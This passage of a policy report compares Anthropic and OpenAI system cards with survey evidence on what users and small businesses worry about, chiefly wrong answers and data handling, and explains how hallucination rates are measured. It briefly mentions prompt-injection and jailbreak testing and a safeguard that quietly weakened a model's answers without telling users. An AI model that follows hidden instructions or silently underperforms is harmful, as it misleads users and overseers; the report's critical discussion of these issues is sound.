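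The tests also do not all cover the product people use. Anthropic ran its honesty and factual tests on Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted customers. When a filter in the public version, Fable 5.1, detects a risky request, it can pass the conversation to an older model. Anthropic tested this arrangement in about 720 simulated sessions and found small declines on several measures, because the older models were less well aligned. The two-page account of this test is some of the only evidence in the card about the whole public system, including its filters and substitute models.

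### Users' concerns in the documents of two developers

OpenAI organises its recent documents differently. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update of the models behind ChatGPT, has separate sections on health and on hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. The hallucination section is about as long as Anthropic's, but the card is far shorter. Its last listed section starts on page 26, so one page is around 4% of the card. More than half of the card concerns severe risks, so OpenAI gives a larger share of its pages than Anthropic does to both factual errors and catastrophe. This comparison is weak evidence of either company's priorities, because the August card is an update and OpenAI refers readers to an earlier card for details of the safeguards.

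OpenAI ran its safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because those account for the vast majority of use, and its capability tests at the highest. But it ran the tests for disallowed content without the filters and other protections used in ChatGPT. A parent reading the scores for violent or sexual material would therefore not see how the model behaves with the added restrictions a child would encounter in the product.

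The table matches common concerns to sections of the two cards. "No heading" means that a card's contents list has no section on the subject, though the card may mention it elsewhere.

| User's concern | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 August update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | About a page, on questions in 41 subjects that the model answers without looking anything up | About a page, on difficult ChatGPT conversations and on medical, legal and financial questions |
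| False claims of finished work | Audit scores and training rates, within the alignment section | No heading |
| Office and legal work | About five pages of benchmarks | No heading |
| Health questions | Two benchmarks | Four sets of scores, one for clinicians' use |
| Mental health and young users | Sections on child safety, self-harm and eating disorders | Simulated long conversations and separate tests for under-18s |
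| Hidden instructions in files or web pages | About nine pages | A short section |
| Use of customers' data in training | Lists "public and private datasets", without stating whether they include users' conversations | One sentence, stating that training data include information from users |
| Storage, retention and access | No heading | No heading |
| Outages and withdrawal of service | No heading | No heading |
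| Who pays for mistakes | No heading | No heading; a footnote refers to the terms of use |

Both companies report on wrong answers, but neither gives a figure that a customer could apply directly, because OpenAI's questions come from conversations where errors were likely and Anthropic's come from a quiz. Both companies give more space to mental health and young people, where failures can be grave and have drawn public attention. The last three rows concern the business relationship rather than the model's behaviour, and both cards have the same gap in coverage there.

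In the row on training data, the answer to a user's concern can depend on one sentence. In its Claude 4 card, Anthropic acknowledged using data from users who had opted in. The corresponding passage for Fable 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. "Private datasets" could include users' conversations or only material that the company bought. A customer comparing the two cards could not tell whether the practice had changed or only the wording. OpenAI states more clearly that it trains on information from users, but doesn't explain which users or how they can refuse.

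OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that a card can also change after release. OpenAI published it as a web page on 3 September and corrected the model's health scores on 22 September, after finding that it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. A week later it added an appendix on dots, its always-on personal agents, which run on Astra. A customer deciding whether to let an agent handle email or purchases needs information about that product, and the appendix at least names it in a document that is mainly about a model. But someone who relied on the first health scores would have had to return to the page to discover the error.

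The Astra card includes tests of agents acting through services a user has connected to ChatGPT. As in the August card, OpenAI cautions that the test cases are difficult and that the error rates do not represent normal use. For young users, OpenAI tests the model with age protections in place, which makes those results more relevant to a family than scores for the model without them.

### Answers published elsewhere

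Despite the absence of a heading on data, Anthropic addresses the subject in the material it writes for customers. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the card, it wrote that it was responding to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) includes the heading "Data privacy". The company evidently knows that customers care about how their data is handled.

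Anthropic's support page *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that from 9 June 2026 the company would keep prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations whose existing arrangements had let them avoid any retention, citing safety. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that the company relaxed the policy somewhat in November, letting enterprise customers keep this material on their own servers.

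Retention thus helps guard against misuse but reduces customers' privacy. It fits naturally in a system card, which describes what a developer does to reduce risk. With the details there, a security researcher could judge whether 30 days of records help to catch attackers, and a law firm could decide whether it can put clients' papers into the system. The details could also reasonably stay on a support page, because Anthropic changed the policy between model releases, and a card from September would have been out of date by late November unless revised.

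Availability is harder to classify. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how Anthropic shut down both models for all users worldwide after an emergency US export-control order citing national security. A business that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access through no fault in the model. No evaluation before release could have predicted the order, but a developer could state in advance how much notice customers would get and which older model would remain available.

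### Prominence and checking

The Simula analysis mainly examined how well Anthropic reports its evaluations, rather than which subjects they cover. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal test software, very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers cannot use. They found similar practices at the other two companies, but credited Anthropic with disclosing more about how its models compare with rivals and about contamination, which occurs when a model sees test questions during training.

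Simula's researchers most sharply criticized the card's emphasis. It reported that Mythos 5 handled self-harm risks less well than its predecessor and was less resistant to prompt injection, but the researchers thought Anthropic had given these findings little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. They saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. They also objected to a safeguard that lowered Mythos 5's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users, who might have mistaken deliberately weakened answers for the best the model could do.

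Anthropic's summary for the later 5.1 model is more candid in some respects, reporting mixed results on harmful requests and less honesty under pressure. But the missing login and copying results suggest that Simula's complaint still has some merit. If the summary omits a finding on page 100, a reader with ten minutes is unlikely to see it, however many pages the developer devotes to it.

### Evidence from 186 developers' reports

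*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence of what is normal across the industry, which two companies' cards cannot show. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources from after release. Of those 248, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers who had tested both their own models and other companies'. The models came from companies, universities, non-profit groups and governments.

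The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes; sensitive content such as hate speech; unequal performance for different groups of people; environmental impact; privacy; financial costs; and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 if it had no evaluation of the subject, 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for a problem, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for results with enough detail for a reader to understand them in context. Two annotators independently scored a subset of 390 items to check consistency. OpenAI's statement in the GPT-5.6 card that it filters training data to reduce personal information would probably score 1, because it describes a precaution but gives no result.

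Developers' evaluations averaged 0.77, against 2.64 for third parties'. The difference held for all seven subjects in a statistical model that controlled for the type of organisation, the year and other factors. A developer's odds of a higher score were between roughly a ninth and a hundredth of a third party's, depending on the subject.

The gap is real, but the comparison is not quite like for like. Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for evaluations of these subjects, and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A paper about bias would naturally describe its tests of bias in detail, whereas developers got a zero for every subject they left out of a general report. The figure of 0.77 also seems to include evaluations that developers published later, since the quarterly averages for reports at release work out at about 0.56. By either figure, a typical developer offered less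 than one vague mention per subject.

The scores for individual developers varied widely. The table shows the ten in the researchers' published sample that scored above zero on privacy.

| Developer | Privacy | Sensitive content | Average of all seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.27 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| EleutherAI | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Meta | 0.50 | 1.75 | 1.18 |
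| OpenAI | 0.47 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| BigScience | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Stability AI | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Ai2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Cohere | 0.17 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Anthropic | 0.11 | 1.33 | 0.51 |

Six others scored zero on privacy: AI21 Labs, Baichuan, Hugging Face, Mistral, TII and Z.ai. Anthropic ranked low even though it publishes long cards, another sign that a card's length reveals little about how it covers any one subject. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the study. Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which were both represented among the researchers, did not score especially well.

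For Reuel and colleagues, privacy means the risk that a model has memorised personal information and might reveal it, for example by reproducing a stranger's telephone number from its training data. These privacy scores do not cover what a small business would ask about, which is what the provider does with the text customers type. A developer could earn full marks for testing leakage while storing every conversation indefinitely, or score zero despite deleting every conversation immediately.

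The study's other categories also fit users' concerns only loosely. None covers factual errors, outages or liability, and "financial costs" refers to the expense of training and running a model, not the customer's bill. Unequal performance, meaning that a model works worse for some groups than others, is perhaps the closest to reliability. A business owner whose customers write in Welsh or Polish could use such evidence if the developer had tested those languages.

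### A decline and a partial recovery

Reports covered the seven subjects less as the industry grew. Those released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 1.25, though there were only four of them. By the second quarter of 2025, the average for 22 models was 0.28, and none of their reports included anything on privacy.

Reuel and colleagues also found a decline across successive releases from the same developer, so new developers with weaker reporting habits could explain at most part of the fall. Meta had reported on bias in some detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends. Environmental reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, even though developers had shown they could do it.

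In the third quarter of 2025 the average rose to 0.66, close to its level in early 2024. Privacy rose from zero to 0.64, bias from 0.32 to 1.09 and sensitive content from 0.55 to 1.36, while environmental reporting declined further. That quarter's sample included only 11 models, so one or two thorough reports could account for much of the rise. Document collection ended in October 2025, before the current American disclosure laws took effect and before Anthropic and OpenAI published the 2026 cards discussed above.

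The study supports the view that developers neglect some social questions, but it cannot show that tests for catastrophic risk are the reason. The researchers left out evaluations of subjects such as biological weapons, including those that developers ran with outside groups like METR, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether reporting on these subjects displaced reporting on social questions. They also did not judge the quality of the tests, so a detailed account of a poor test of bias could score 3, higher than a sound test described in a single line.

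### What outsiders can and cannot fill in

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the Stanford project behind the transparency report on Anthropic, aims to score a wider range of subjects. Its 100 indicators cover everything from a model's raw materials to its use. According to Reuel and colleagues, the index also shows uneven reporting, but the edition they discuss covered only 14 models and assessed risk tests broadly, such as by whether a developer had evaluated unintentional harm. Their own study covers fewer subjects in much greater detail.

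The index can cover practices that a study of evaluations would leave out, such as Anthropic's use of data from customers who opted in. But scores on such an index mostly depend on whether a developer discloses a practice, regardless of whether the practice is good for customers. A company that disclosed that it kept conversations for ten years could score higher than one that deleted them overnight without disclosing it.

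Independent researchers can fill some of the gaps developers leave by putting the same questions to any public model and counting the wrong answers, or by comparing its replies to different groups of people. But Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders studying labour conditions, energy use and costs depend on information that only developers hold. Only 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned data or moderation work, and third parties had published almost nothing on it. Researchers also can't find out by questioning a chatbot how long its provider keeps conversations or which employees can read them.

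## What users and small businesses say worries them

Small-business owners most often say they worry about wrong answers and data security. When pollsters ask the general public about AI as a whole, people talk more about misuse, lost jobs and machines escaping human control, and a large majority are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Both sides of the argument over safety disclosures can therefore cite surveys that support their position. How much a survey proves depends on who answered, in what role, and which answers the pollster offered.

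### What small firms report

The FSB set out its survey evidence in a report called *The Confidence Code*. It surveyed 904 small business owners between 11 and 24 November 2025, according to National Technology News' *FSB says AI fears preventing small businesses from adding £42bn*. Of these, 92% had concerns about AI, up from 73% in 2023. Caterer Licensee gives the breakdown:

- inaccurate responses, 54%;
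- security, 39%;
- abuse of intellectual property rights, 39%;
- lack of transparency about how models are trained, 38%;
- exposure to legal liability, 30%;
- uncertainty about using AI legally, ethically and responsibly, 27%.

Liability comes fairly low on this list, although the FSB gives responsibility for mistakes a prominent place in its proposals. Worries about liability and inaccuracy overlap, however, because a wrong answer matters to a business largely for what it may cost. An owner who named inaccuracy may have had that cost in mind.

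The rise since 2023 may be partly because many more owners have now seen a chatbot make a mistake. The share of small firms using AI went from 20% to 55% over the same period. A change in who was surveyed could also have contributed. The earlier figure probably comes from the survey behind FSB's *Redefining Intelligence*, whose respondents were FSB members, while National Technology News describes the new respondents only as small business owners.

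American data fit the explanation from experience. Each year, the regional banks of the US Federal Reserve survey firms with fewer than 500 employees. The *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) covers 6,525 firms with at least one employee that replied between 3 September and 14 November 2025. About four in five also answered optional questions on AI. Firms that used AI, or planned to within a year, selected the challenges they had experienced. Firms with no such plans selected their reasons for not using it.

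| | Firms using AI | Firms planning to use AI | Firms with no plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including bias and misinformation | 46% | 25% | 17% |
| Finding or adapting tools | 43% | 54% | 19% |
| Data security and privacy | 28% | 29% | 18% |
| Time | 25% | 37% | 12% |
| Cost | 21% | 32% | 13% |
| Ethical or social concerns | 18% | 19% | 16% |

Firms that use AI are nearly twice as likely to report trouble with accuracy as firms that are only planning to use it, but the two groups are almost equally likely to report concerns about data. One plausible reason is that owners discover wrong answers by using a product but can't tell from using it who else can read their data. If so, experience can partly make up for missing information about reliability, but not about data handling. The evidence for this is indirect, because the survey compares different firms at one time rather than following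 the same firms as they adopt AI. The sample is also not random. Business organisations passed on many of the invitations, and the researchers weighted the replies to match the national population of small firms.

Owners in Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) most often reported concerns about data privacy and security. Babson College and David Binder Research surveyed 1,256 participants in the bank's own small-business programme between 27 January and 4 February 2026. Among those using AI, 50% had faced these concerns, 49% had lacked technical expertise and 48% had struggled to choose tools. The bank's announcement gives no figure for concerns about accuracy. Reimagine Main Street (2025) surveyed American small businesses in May 2025 and also found privacy and data security among the barriers for owners close to adopting AI, along with too little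 time to learn and unclear benefits.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a larger study, *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from IFF Research and Technopolis. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025, then held longer conversations with 100 of them. In these conversations, businesses most often named data security and accuracy as the challenges of deploying AI safely. Large firms tended to put data security first, and small ones accuracy. A small retailer complained that "AI gets it wrong quite a lot of times", which caused trouble with refunds and false information in advertising. Like the dental practice, an architecture practice raised the question of responsibility, asking who would be liable if an AI tool contributed a mistake to a building's design.

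### How the questions shape the answers

The British study also shows how much a result can depend on the method. In the telephone survey, only 2% of 700 firms that use AI mentioned confidentiality or data protection when asked what was holding them back from using it more widely. In the longer conversations, data security was among the most common answers. This is probably because the telephone interviewers did not offer data protection as an answer, so the 2% are firms that raised it themselves. In the longer conversations, interviewers asked specifically about deploying AI safely, which would naturally bring data to mind.

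Putting the surveys side by side shows how little a single percentage means without its question.

| Survey | What the question covered | Accuracy | Data security or privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB: 904 UK owners, November 2025 | Concerns about AI | 54% | 39% ("security") |
| Goldman Sachs: AI users among 1,256 US owners, early 2026 | Challenges faced in using AI | No figure published | 50% |
| Federal Reserve Banks: 2,203 US firms using AI, autumn 2025 | Challenges experienced | 46% | 28% |
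| DSIT: 700 UK firms using AI, early 2025 | Factors hindering wider use | No figure published | 2% |

A firm can worry about a data leak without having experienced one, so a question about concerns should produce higher figures than a question about challenges. The answer options also affect the results. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2025 Small Business Credit Survey* (2025) did not list legal liability or intellectual property, although firms could write in another challenge. Its results therefore do not show that American owners care less about these subjects than the British owners who saw them on the FSB's list.

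*AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) analysed more than 8,500 replies to an open question in the Federal Reserve's 2024 survey, which asked whether a business was using or planning to use AI and, if so, which tools and for what purpose. The question did not mention worries, but some owners volunteered them. A precision machine shop wrote that AI was "still too unpredictable" for parts that have to be perfect. An owner with confidential client data warned that "AI gets rights to your data once you let it in the hen house". Others feared losing personal contact with customers, or objected to suppliers adding AI to software they already used. One respondent could not switch it off in a bookkeeping program.

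These replies are good evidence that owners worry about accuracy, data and intellectual property even when no pollster lists those worries for them. They can't show how common the worries are, because Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues did not count them and most respondents would have seen no reason to mention any. The complaint about bookkeeping software also complicates the case for cards aimed at buyers, because that owner never chose an AI product and so had no occasion to compare suppliers.

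Surveys of the public show a similar gap between prompted and unprompted answers. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* reported that 75% selected irresponsible use of AI from a list of concerns and 74% selected its use to spread misinformation. In open-ended interviews by YouGov, 32% of British participants raised misuse and harm. One man described a criminal imitating a child's voice to send a parent a false alarm. The questions and samples also differed, so the use of a list may not explain the whole gap, but many people will probably agree that something worries them even if they wouldn't have raised it themselves.

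Summaries can distort results too. DSIT calls ethical concerns the most significant barrier to adopting AI because 80% of the firms that named them rated them significant. But only 22% of firms named them, so they were a significant barrier for about 18% of all firms. By the same calculation, having no identified use for AI was a significant barrier for about 44%. The FSB's 92% has a related weakness, since it appears to count an owner with one mild concern the same as an owner with six serious ones.

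Even the meaning of "using AI" varies between surveys. DSIT found 16% of firms using it in early 2025, and the FSB found 55% that November. Two surveys from 2026 also differ. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that 21% of firms use AI regularly, while Simply Business' *AI use among UK small businesses more than doubles in a year* reports that 47% use AI tools. Someone who asks a chatbot for a slogan once a month might count as a user in one survey but not in another, and would have had far fewer chances to notice errors than a daily user.

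Most sponsors also have an interest in the subject. The FSB used its findings to support its requests to government, and its *AI Made Simple for Small Businesses* promotes an advice service that the FSB runs with Microsoft. Goldman Sachs surveyed people from its own programme and reported that 73% would benefit from more training and resources, and that 85% supported a bill to provide training. A sponsor chooses the questions and decides which answers to publicise, though this doesn't mean the figures are wrong. The Federal Reserve has no AI product to sell and no campaign for model cards, and accuracy still came first among the firms in its survey that use AI, which makes the FSB's main finding more credible.

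### Citizens, users and owners

A café owner might vote for a candidate who promises to regulate AI, use one chatbot to plan a holiday and put another on the café's website. As a citizen, the owner has reason to care about how AI affects everyone, including people who never use it. As a user, the owner wants to know whether a chatbot's answers are right and who can see their questions. Running the café also brings duties to customers and staff.

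Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed Americans as citizens between 24 and 27 September 2026. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Respondents supported, by 86% to 9%, requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives the sample as 1,202 adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, and adds that nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development to understand the risks better.

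These results suggest that catastrophic risk concerns the public as well as specialists. Asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. Developers' tests for weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment address both fears. If system cards should reflect what the public cares about, there is a strong case for including these subjects.

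The timing may have raised the figures, because the poll followed the summer's break-ins and Amodei's call for a slowdown. But the concern predates those events. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 75% of British respondents were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. Wording also has some effect. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) covers another American poll from September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which apparently describes the same poll, refers to people who see a moderate risk. Rating a risk as moderate requires judging its size, whereas a person can be somewhat concerned about something very unlikely. With either wording, well over half of respondents took the possibility seriously.

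People also have worries that neither a system card nor the FSB's proposed card would address. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

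When people answer as users of AI, their worries are closer to those of the business owners. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that concerns centre on privacy and trust. In the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, the most common barrier to using AI was a lack of trust in its content, named by 38%, and data privacy was another leading barrier. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, reported in Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*, found that 76% of Americans thought they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever. British consumers also worry about how businesses in general handle their data. In Which?'s *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI*, 72% were worried about the security of data they share and 71% about how businesses collect and use data about them. Other companies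 may therefore have contributed to the distrust that AI providers face.

Some people encounter AI in a fourth role, when an organisation uses it to make decisions about them. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) found that the share of British adults concerned about using AI to assess eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in 2024/25. Facial recognition in policing worried 39% of the population, but 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. Someone whose benefits claim goes through such a system did not choose it and cannot switch to another. They are in a similar position to the bystanders in the case for disclosures about catastrophic risk, though the harm here is more familiar.

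The public and business owners report different worries partly because pollsters ask the public about human survival and business owners about tools. A fairer test would ask the same people both sets of questions. DSIT came closest in its 100 conversations, when interviewers asked about risks to a business's own industry and then about risks to society. Data security and accuracy came up both times, but concerns about lost human contact, over-reliance and job losses were more common when the subject was society. Many businesses expected significant job losses across the economy but not in their own industry. The same person does seem to answer differently in different roles, but neither answer is more genuine, since an owner can want both an error rate for an invoicing tool and tests for biological weapons.

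Views also vary by country. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, shows that people in Indonesia and China were much more optimistic than people in Japan. In an international survey included in the report, 59% of respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, while 52% said they made them nervous. The detailed evidence on small firms above comes only from Britain and the United States, and owners elsewhere may rank their worries differently.

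### Concern alongside use

In DSIT's conversations, most businesses said that their doubts about trust had not prevented or delayed their deployment of AI. One exception was a transport business that tried cameras meant to detect people and moving objects near its trucks, found them unreliable and held back from installing more. The majority view comes only from the 100 firms that agreed to a second interview, not from all 3,500, so it isn't a national figure.

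Federal Reserve figures suggest much the same about firms with no plans to use AI. Of these firms, 56% said that AI did not apply to their business and 30% said that they preferred not to use it, while fewer than a fifth cited data security or accuracy. Better information about security and accuracy might persuade some of them, but most gave other reasons.

This weakens the FSB's claim that fears about data, liability and copyright are holding back £42 billion a year. According to National Technology News, the FSB took the 3% average rise in revenue that firms reported after adopting AI, then assumed that half of the 45% of firms not using AI would start and that existing users would increase their use by half. It applied these gains to the roughly £2.8 trillion that small and medium-sized businesses turn over each year, which gave about £19 billion from new users and about £23 billion from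 existing ones. The calculation doesn't measure the effect of fear, and would give the same result if every non-user were held back by cost or had no use for the technology.

Concern probably affects how firms use AI more than whether they use it. One health business told the Federal Reserve "We use AI for marketing purposes only", because of the American law on patients' privacy. Many firms also respond by checking AI outputs. In DSIT's telephone survey, 84% of AI-using firms said that staff gave at least some input to AI outputs or checked them, and 67% said that they did so to a significant degree. Unreliability therefore takes up staff time at these firms even when no error reaches a customer. Information about reliability might help them most in deciding which work needs checking.

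Members of the public also have doubts about AI even when they use it. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* found that many people hold both positive and negative views. Jack Stilgoe, one of the researchers, said that even the people who use AI most are ambivalent. The Tony Blair Institute found that 26% of weekly users regard AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. Weekly users may be less alarmed than non-users and still have reservations. The comparison doesn't show that using AI reassures people, because people who fear AI are less likely to start using it.

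Continued use of AI is weak evidence that people are satisfied with what they know about it. An owner may accept a risk because competitors use AI, and several businesses told DSIT they felt they had to adopt it to keep up. High concern is also weak evidence that better information would change what people do.

### What would reassure people

Most of these surveys ask what worries people, but few ask what evidence would satisfy them. An owner who fears wrong answers might want a published error rate, a certificate from an inspector, a promise of compensation or just a better product. The reported results of the business surveys don't show which of these options owners would prefer or how much they would pay for it.

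The public surveys come closest to measuring what people want assured with a question about law. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence*, which covers the same British research as the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that 72% of adults supported laws regulating AI, and that many linked such laws to how comfortable they would feel. Quinnipiac's finding that 86% favoured independent safety standards is also relevant to assurance, because companies would have to meet those standards but would not write them. But the question didn't specify what the standards would cover, so one respondent could have been thinking of biological weapons and another of bad medical advice.

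The word "independent" may have mattered to many of them. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If they also distrust what the companies publish, a card that covered every question on the FSB's list might still not reassure them unless someone else had checked it. On 29 September, the day before Quinnipiac published its results, President Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to voluntary measures including outside safety assessments, according to Claims Journal. Quinnipiac had already finished its interviews, which asked about required standards, so the poll doesn't show whether people would accept voluntary ones.

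Some people may want control more than information. YouGov found in December 2025 that 72% of British adults would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval, and only 18% trusted it to make decisions or take actions. Requiring a user's approval before an AI agent sends a payment could help these people more than a document about how often agents go wrong. There is less evidence about accountability. In City AM's *Britain is using AI, but wants a human boss*, Matthew Ringelheim of the consultancy EY says that many consumers want more clarity about who is accountable when AI makes decisions for them, but this is an adviser's view of the market, not a survey result.

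Businesses made the most specific requests, in conversations with DSIT. Some wanted a list of approved AI tools with a good reputation, and others asked for guidance on data protection or on uses in their own sector. Firms without plans to adopt AI wanted to see it working in businesses of a similar size in the same industry. Some thought clear regulation would protect them if something went wrong. Most of these firms were asking for other people's judgement or experience, which suggests that an approved list might suit them better than a detailed card, even a well-written one.

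A few businesses told DSIT that they trusted AI a great deal. They often believed that developers had rigorously tested their systems and built them to be accurate and store data securely, and some had more confidence in big brands. The developers have tested their models at length, but the Anthropic and OpenAI cards contain little on factual accuracy and have no section on data storage. These businesses may therefore be relying on assurances that the published tests do not provide.

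## Whether reliability can be stated before release in a form users can apply

Before subscribing to an AI model for tax summaries or product descriptions, a business would like to know how often the model will be wrong. Developers measure errors before release, but mostly on hard questions, so the results can show that a model has improved without showing how often it will fail at that business's tasks. Better measures exist, and OpenAI has published some of them, but each covers only part of what a user needs to know.

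### How OpenAI tests for hallucinations

OpenAI's August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 describes a test that starts with three sets of prompts:

- **Factuality-heavy prompts** represent ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. OpenAI calls this its primary set.
- **User-flagged failures** are conversations, stripped of identifying details, in which users of earlier models reported a factual error.
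- **High-stakes prompts** are difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

The new model answers the prompts, and a second AI model with web access looks for factual errors in the answers. OpenAI then calculates the share of all claims that contain an error and the share of answers with at least one error, and compares both with the rates for an older model, GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for paying users, had error rates roughly 60% lower on all three sets of prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model for free users, had error rates over 60% lower on the high-stakes prompts and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

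OpenAI describes all three as challenging prompt sets, meaning it chose questions that models are likely to get wrong. Hard questions make improvements easier to detect because they produce more errors to compare. If a model gets 99% of ordinary questions right, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten errors, and chance can easily hide a real improvement. But OpenAI says in the card that the resulting rates "do not reflect production prevalence", so they don't show what share of ChatGPT's answers are wrong.

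The user-flagged set is also biased in favor of new models, because it consists of conversations where earlier models failed. A new model that was no better overall but made different mistakes would still appear to improve. In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI similarly says it expected older models to do worse on jailbreak tests because the prompts were designed to defeat those models. This bias in the user-flagged set probably doesn't explain most of Sol's improvement, because Sol improved about as much on the other two sets.

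The AI grader can also make mistakes. If it misses half of all errors, whichever model made them, the measured error rates will be half the true ones, but the percentage reduction in errors from one model to the other will be correct. If it also flags some correct answers, the reduction will look smaller than it is. A grader with web access can check a tax threshold against a government page, but it can't check whether the model copied the right total from a customer's private invoice.

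### What a 60% cut means for one firm

For a firm that asks for 200 answers a month, the value of a 60% cut in mistakes depends on how often the old model made them in that firm's work.

| | Old error rate of 5% | Old error rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers a month with the old model | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong answers a month after a 60% cut | 4 | 0.4 |
| Checking time per error found, at three minutes an answer | 2.5 hours | 25 hours |

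The last row assumes that staff spend ten hours a month checking every answer from the new model and catch every mistake. With an old rate of 5%, they would find an error every two and a half hours, and the firm might reasonably keep checking everything. With an old rate of 0.5%, it might check only the answers that money or a legal duty depends on. The firm cannot tell from the card which column applies, because OpenAI's rates are for a set of hard questions rather than the firm's own.

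OpenAI told ChatGPT users even less. The main evidence on accuracy in its announcement of the update, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), comes from an internal test on financial, medical and legal prompts. Answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The announcement does not give the starting rate or repeat the card's warning about prevalence, although it links to the card. A reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT now makes about a third as many mistakes in everyday use.

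### From claims to whole answers

Users act on whole answers, and even a low error rate per claim can leave many long answers with a mistake. If 1% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about 18% of 20-claim answers would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^20), as would about 63% of 100-claim reports.

Errors are often not independent. A model that gets one tax rule wrong may get five figures wrong in the same answer. At an error rate of 1% per claim, answers with 20 claims contain 0.2 errors on average. If the errors always came in groups of five, only 4% of answers would be affected, though those would be badly wrong. A developer therefore needs to publish both the error rate per claim and the share of answers that contain an error, since users can't reliably work out one from the other.

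OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows that accuracy per claim can improve much more than accuracy per answer. On conversations flagged by users, it reports that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per answer. The 23% figure is puzzling as worded, because such an increase is possible only if no more than 81% of claims were correct before. OpenAI may have meant that errors were 23% less frequent.

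Shorter answers have the opposite effect. OpenAI designed the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol to give more focused replies, and its answers on HealthBench, a test of health advice, averaged 1,514 characters, against 1,922 for GPT-5.5 Instant. If its answers to the factual prompts were also shorter, they had fewer chances for error. That could help explain why the announcement's figure, which counts whole answers, is higher than the card's rough 60%. A user may welcome a shorter answer, but it could also leave out something the user needed, and a count of false statements would not include that omission.

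### One model, several error rates

OpenAI has previously published figures closer to everyday use. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, it measured hallucinations on prompts "representative of real ChatGPT production conversations". According to the website Aigazine, 0.8% of the claims by the model's Thinking version were wrong, and 5.8% of its answers had at least one major error. A firm that asked 200 similar questions a month could therefore plan for about 12 answers with a major error.

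The firm would still need to know the settings. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that draws on reporting by Mashable, gives an average hallucination rate of 10.9% for the same model, and a lower rate with web browsing switched on. At 10.9%, the firm would expect about 22 flawed answers instead of 12. Browsing probably explains the difference between the two published figures. A business can often control that setting, so an error rate given without it would leave out something the business could act on.

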